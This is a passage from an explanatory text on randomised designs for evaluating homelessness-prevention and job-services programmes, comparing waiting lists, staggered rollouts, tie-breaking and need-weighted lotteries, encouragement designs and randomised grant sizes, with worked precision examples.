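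This research suggests that a city should expect some complaints even about a trial that leaves nobody worse off. It doesn't answer the critics of Homebase, who objected that the control group got a list of other organisations. They would presumably also have objected if the city had closed Homebase to everyone.

### Designs that withhold less

An agency can often learn about its programme without refusing help to half of the people who need it, but each alternative reduces precision or limits what the agency can learn.

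With a waiting list, everyone gets help eventually and a lottery decides when. The agency observes Y0, the outcome without help, only while people wait, so it can't measure long-term effects. In Santa Clara, most of the reduction in homelessness came more than three months after the lottery, so a three-month waiting list would have missed it. A waiting list also does little for someone facing eviction next week.

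Homebase opened in different neighbourhoods at different times, and researchers compared neighbourhoods that already had a centre with those still waiting for one. Columbia Public Health's *Before A Family Loses Its Home, There’s Homebase* reports that an estimated 5% to 11% of at-risk families in the areas served avoided shelter between 2004 and 2008. This method withholds no help beyond the delay in opening. It also captures effects on neighbours, such as when a family that keeps its flat leaves one fewer for somebody else. But the order of opening was not random, so the estimate is wrong if neighbourhoods with early centres were already changing differently from the others.

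Kentucky took part in the unemployment scheme mentioned earlier, which scored claimants by how long they were likely to stay on benefits. Local offices gave places on compulsory job services to the claimants with the highest scores first. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them by lottery. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) studied nearly 2,000 claimants in these tied groups. Those selected spent 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits than those who were not, and earned over $1,000 more afterwards. Most of the effect came from people who left benefits early, many of them before attending any services.

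This lottery is easy to defend because the agency has already used all the information in its score. Researchers also don't need to fit straight lines, as they did for Wisconsin's threshold, because the people they compare have the same score. Most claimants fall outside the ties, though, and Kentucky's study can't show what the services did for the people with the very highest scores, who always got a place. But the last funded score varied between offices and weeks, so the ties covered more than one level of risk.

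**Odds that rise with need.** An agency can give everyone some chance of help and give people in greater need a better chance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 grants. Half of the applicants have a 6% risk of homelessness and half have a 2% risk, and a grant cuts either risk by three-quarters.

| How the agency allocates 500 grants | Cases prevented | Applicants needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
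| Highest risk first | 22.5 | No comparison possible |
| 80% chance for high risk, 20% for low | 19.5 | 1,560 |
| 50% chance for everyone | 15 | 1,000 |

The uneven lottery prevents most of the homelessness that strict ranking would and still leaves a comparison group at each level of risk. It needs about 56% more applicants than an even lottery for the same precision, because one of the two groups at each level is small. Analysts must also adjust for risk when they compare people with and without grants. In this example, 1.3% of people with a grant become homeless and 2.8% of those without one, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The true average effect is 3 points, twice as large, because the grants go mainly to people at high risk. The weighting used in Allegheny corrects this, and here the odds don't have to be estimated because the agency set them.

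In an encouragement design, the agency leaves help open to everyone and randomises only a reminder or an offer of assistance with the forms. If the reminder raises the share of people who get help from 30% to 45%, dividing the change in homelessness by 0.15 gives the effect of the help on the people the reminder persuaded. This design is the easiest to defend, but it is often impractical for rare outcomes. If help cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, the reminder changes the overall rate by only 0.3 points, and the trial needs about 55,000 people per group. The design also doesn't measure the effect on people who would seek help without a reminder, or who would not seek it even with one.

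Los Angeles also randomises the size of its grants. According to County News, single people who enrol can receive either $4,000 or $6,000 and families start at $6,000 or $8,000, so everyone who enrols gets something. The comparison measures only the effect of the extra $2,000. If the extra money makes no difference, the smaller grant may be enough, or neither grant may have any effect.
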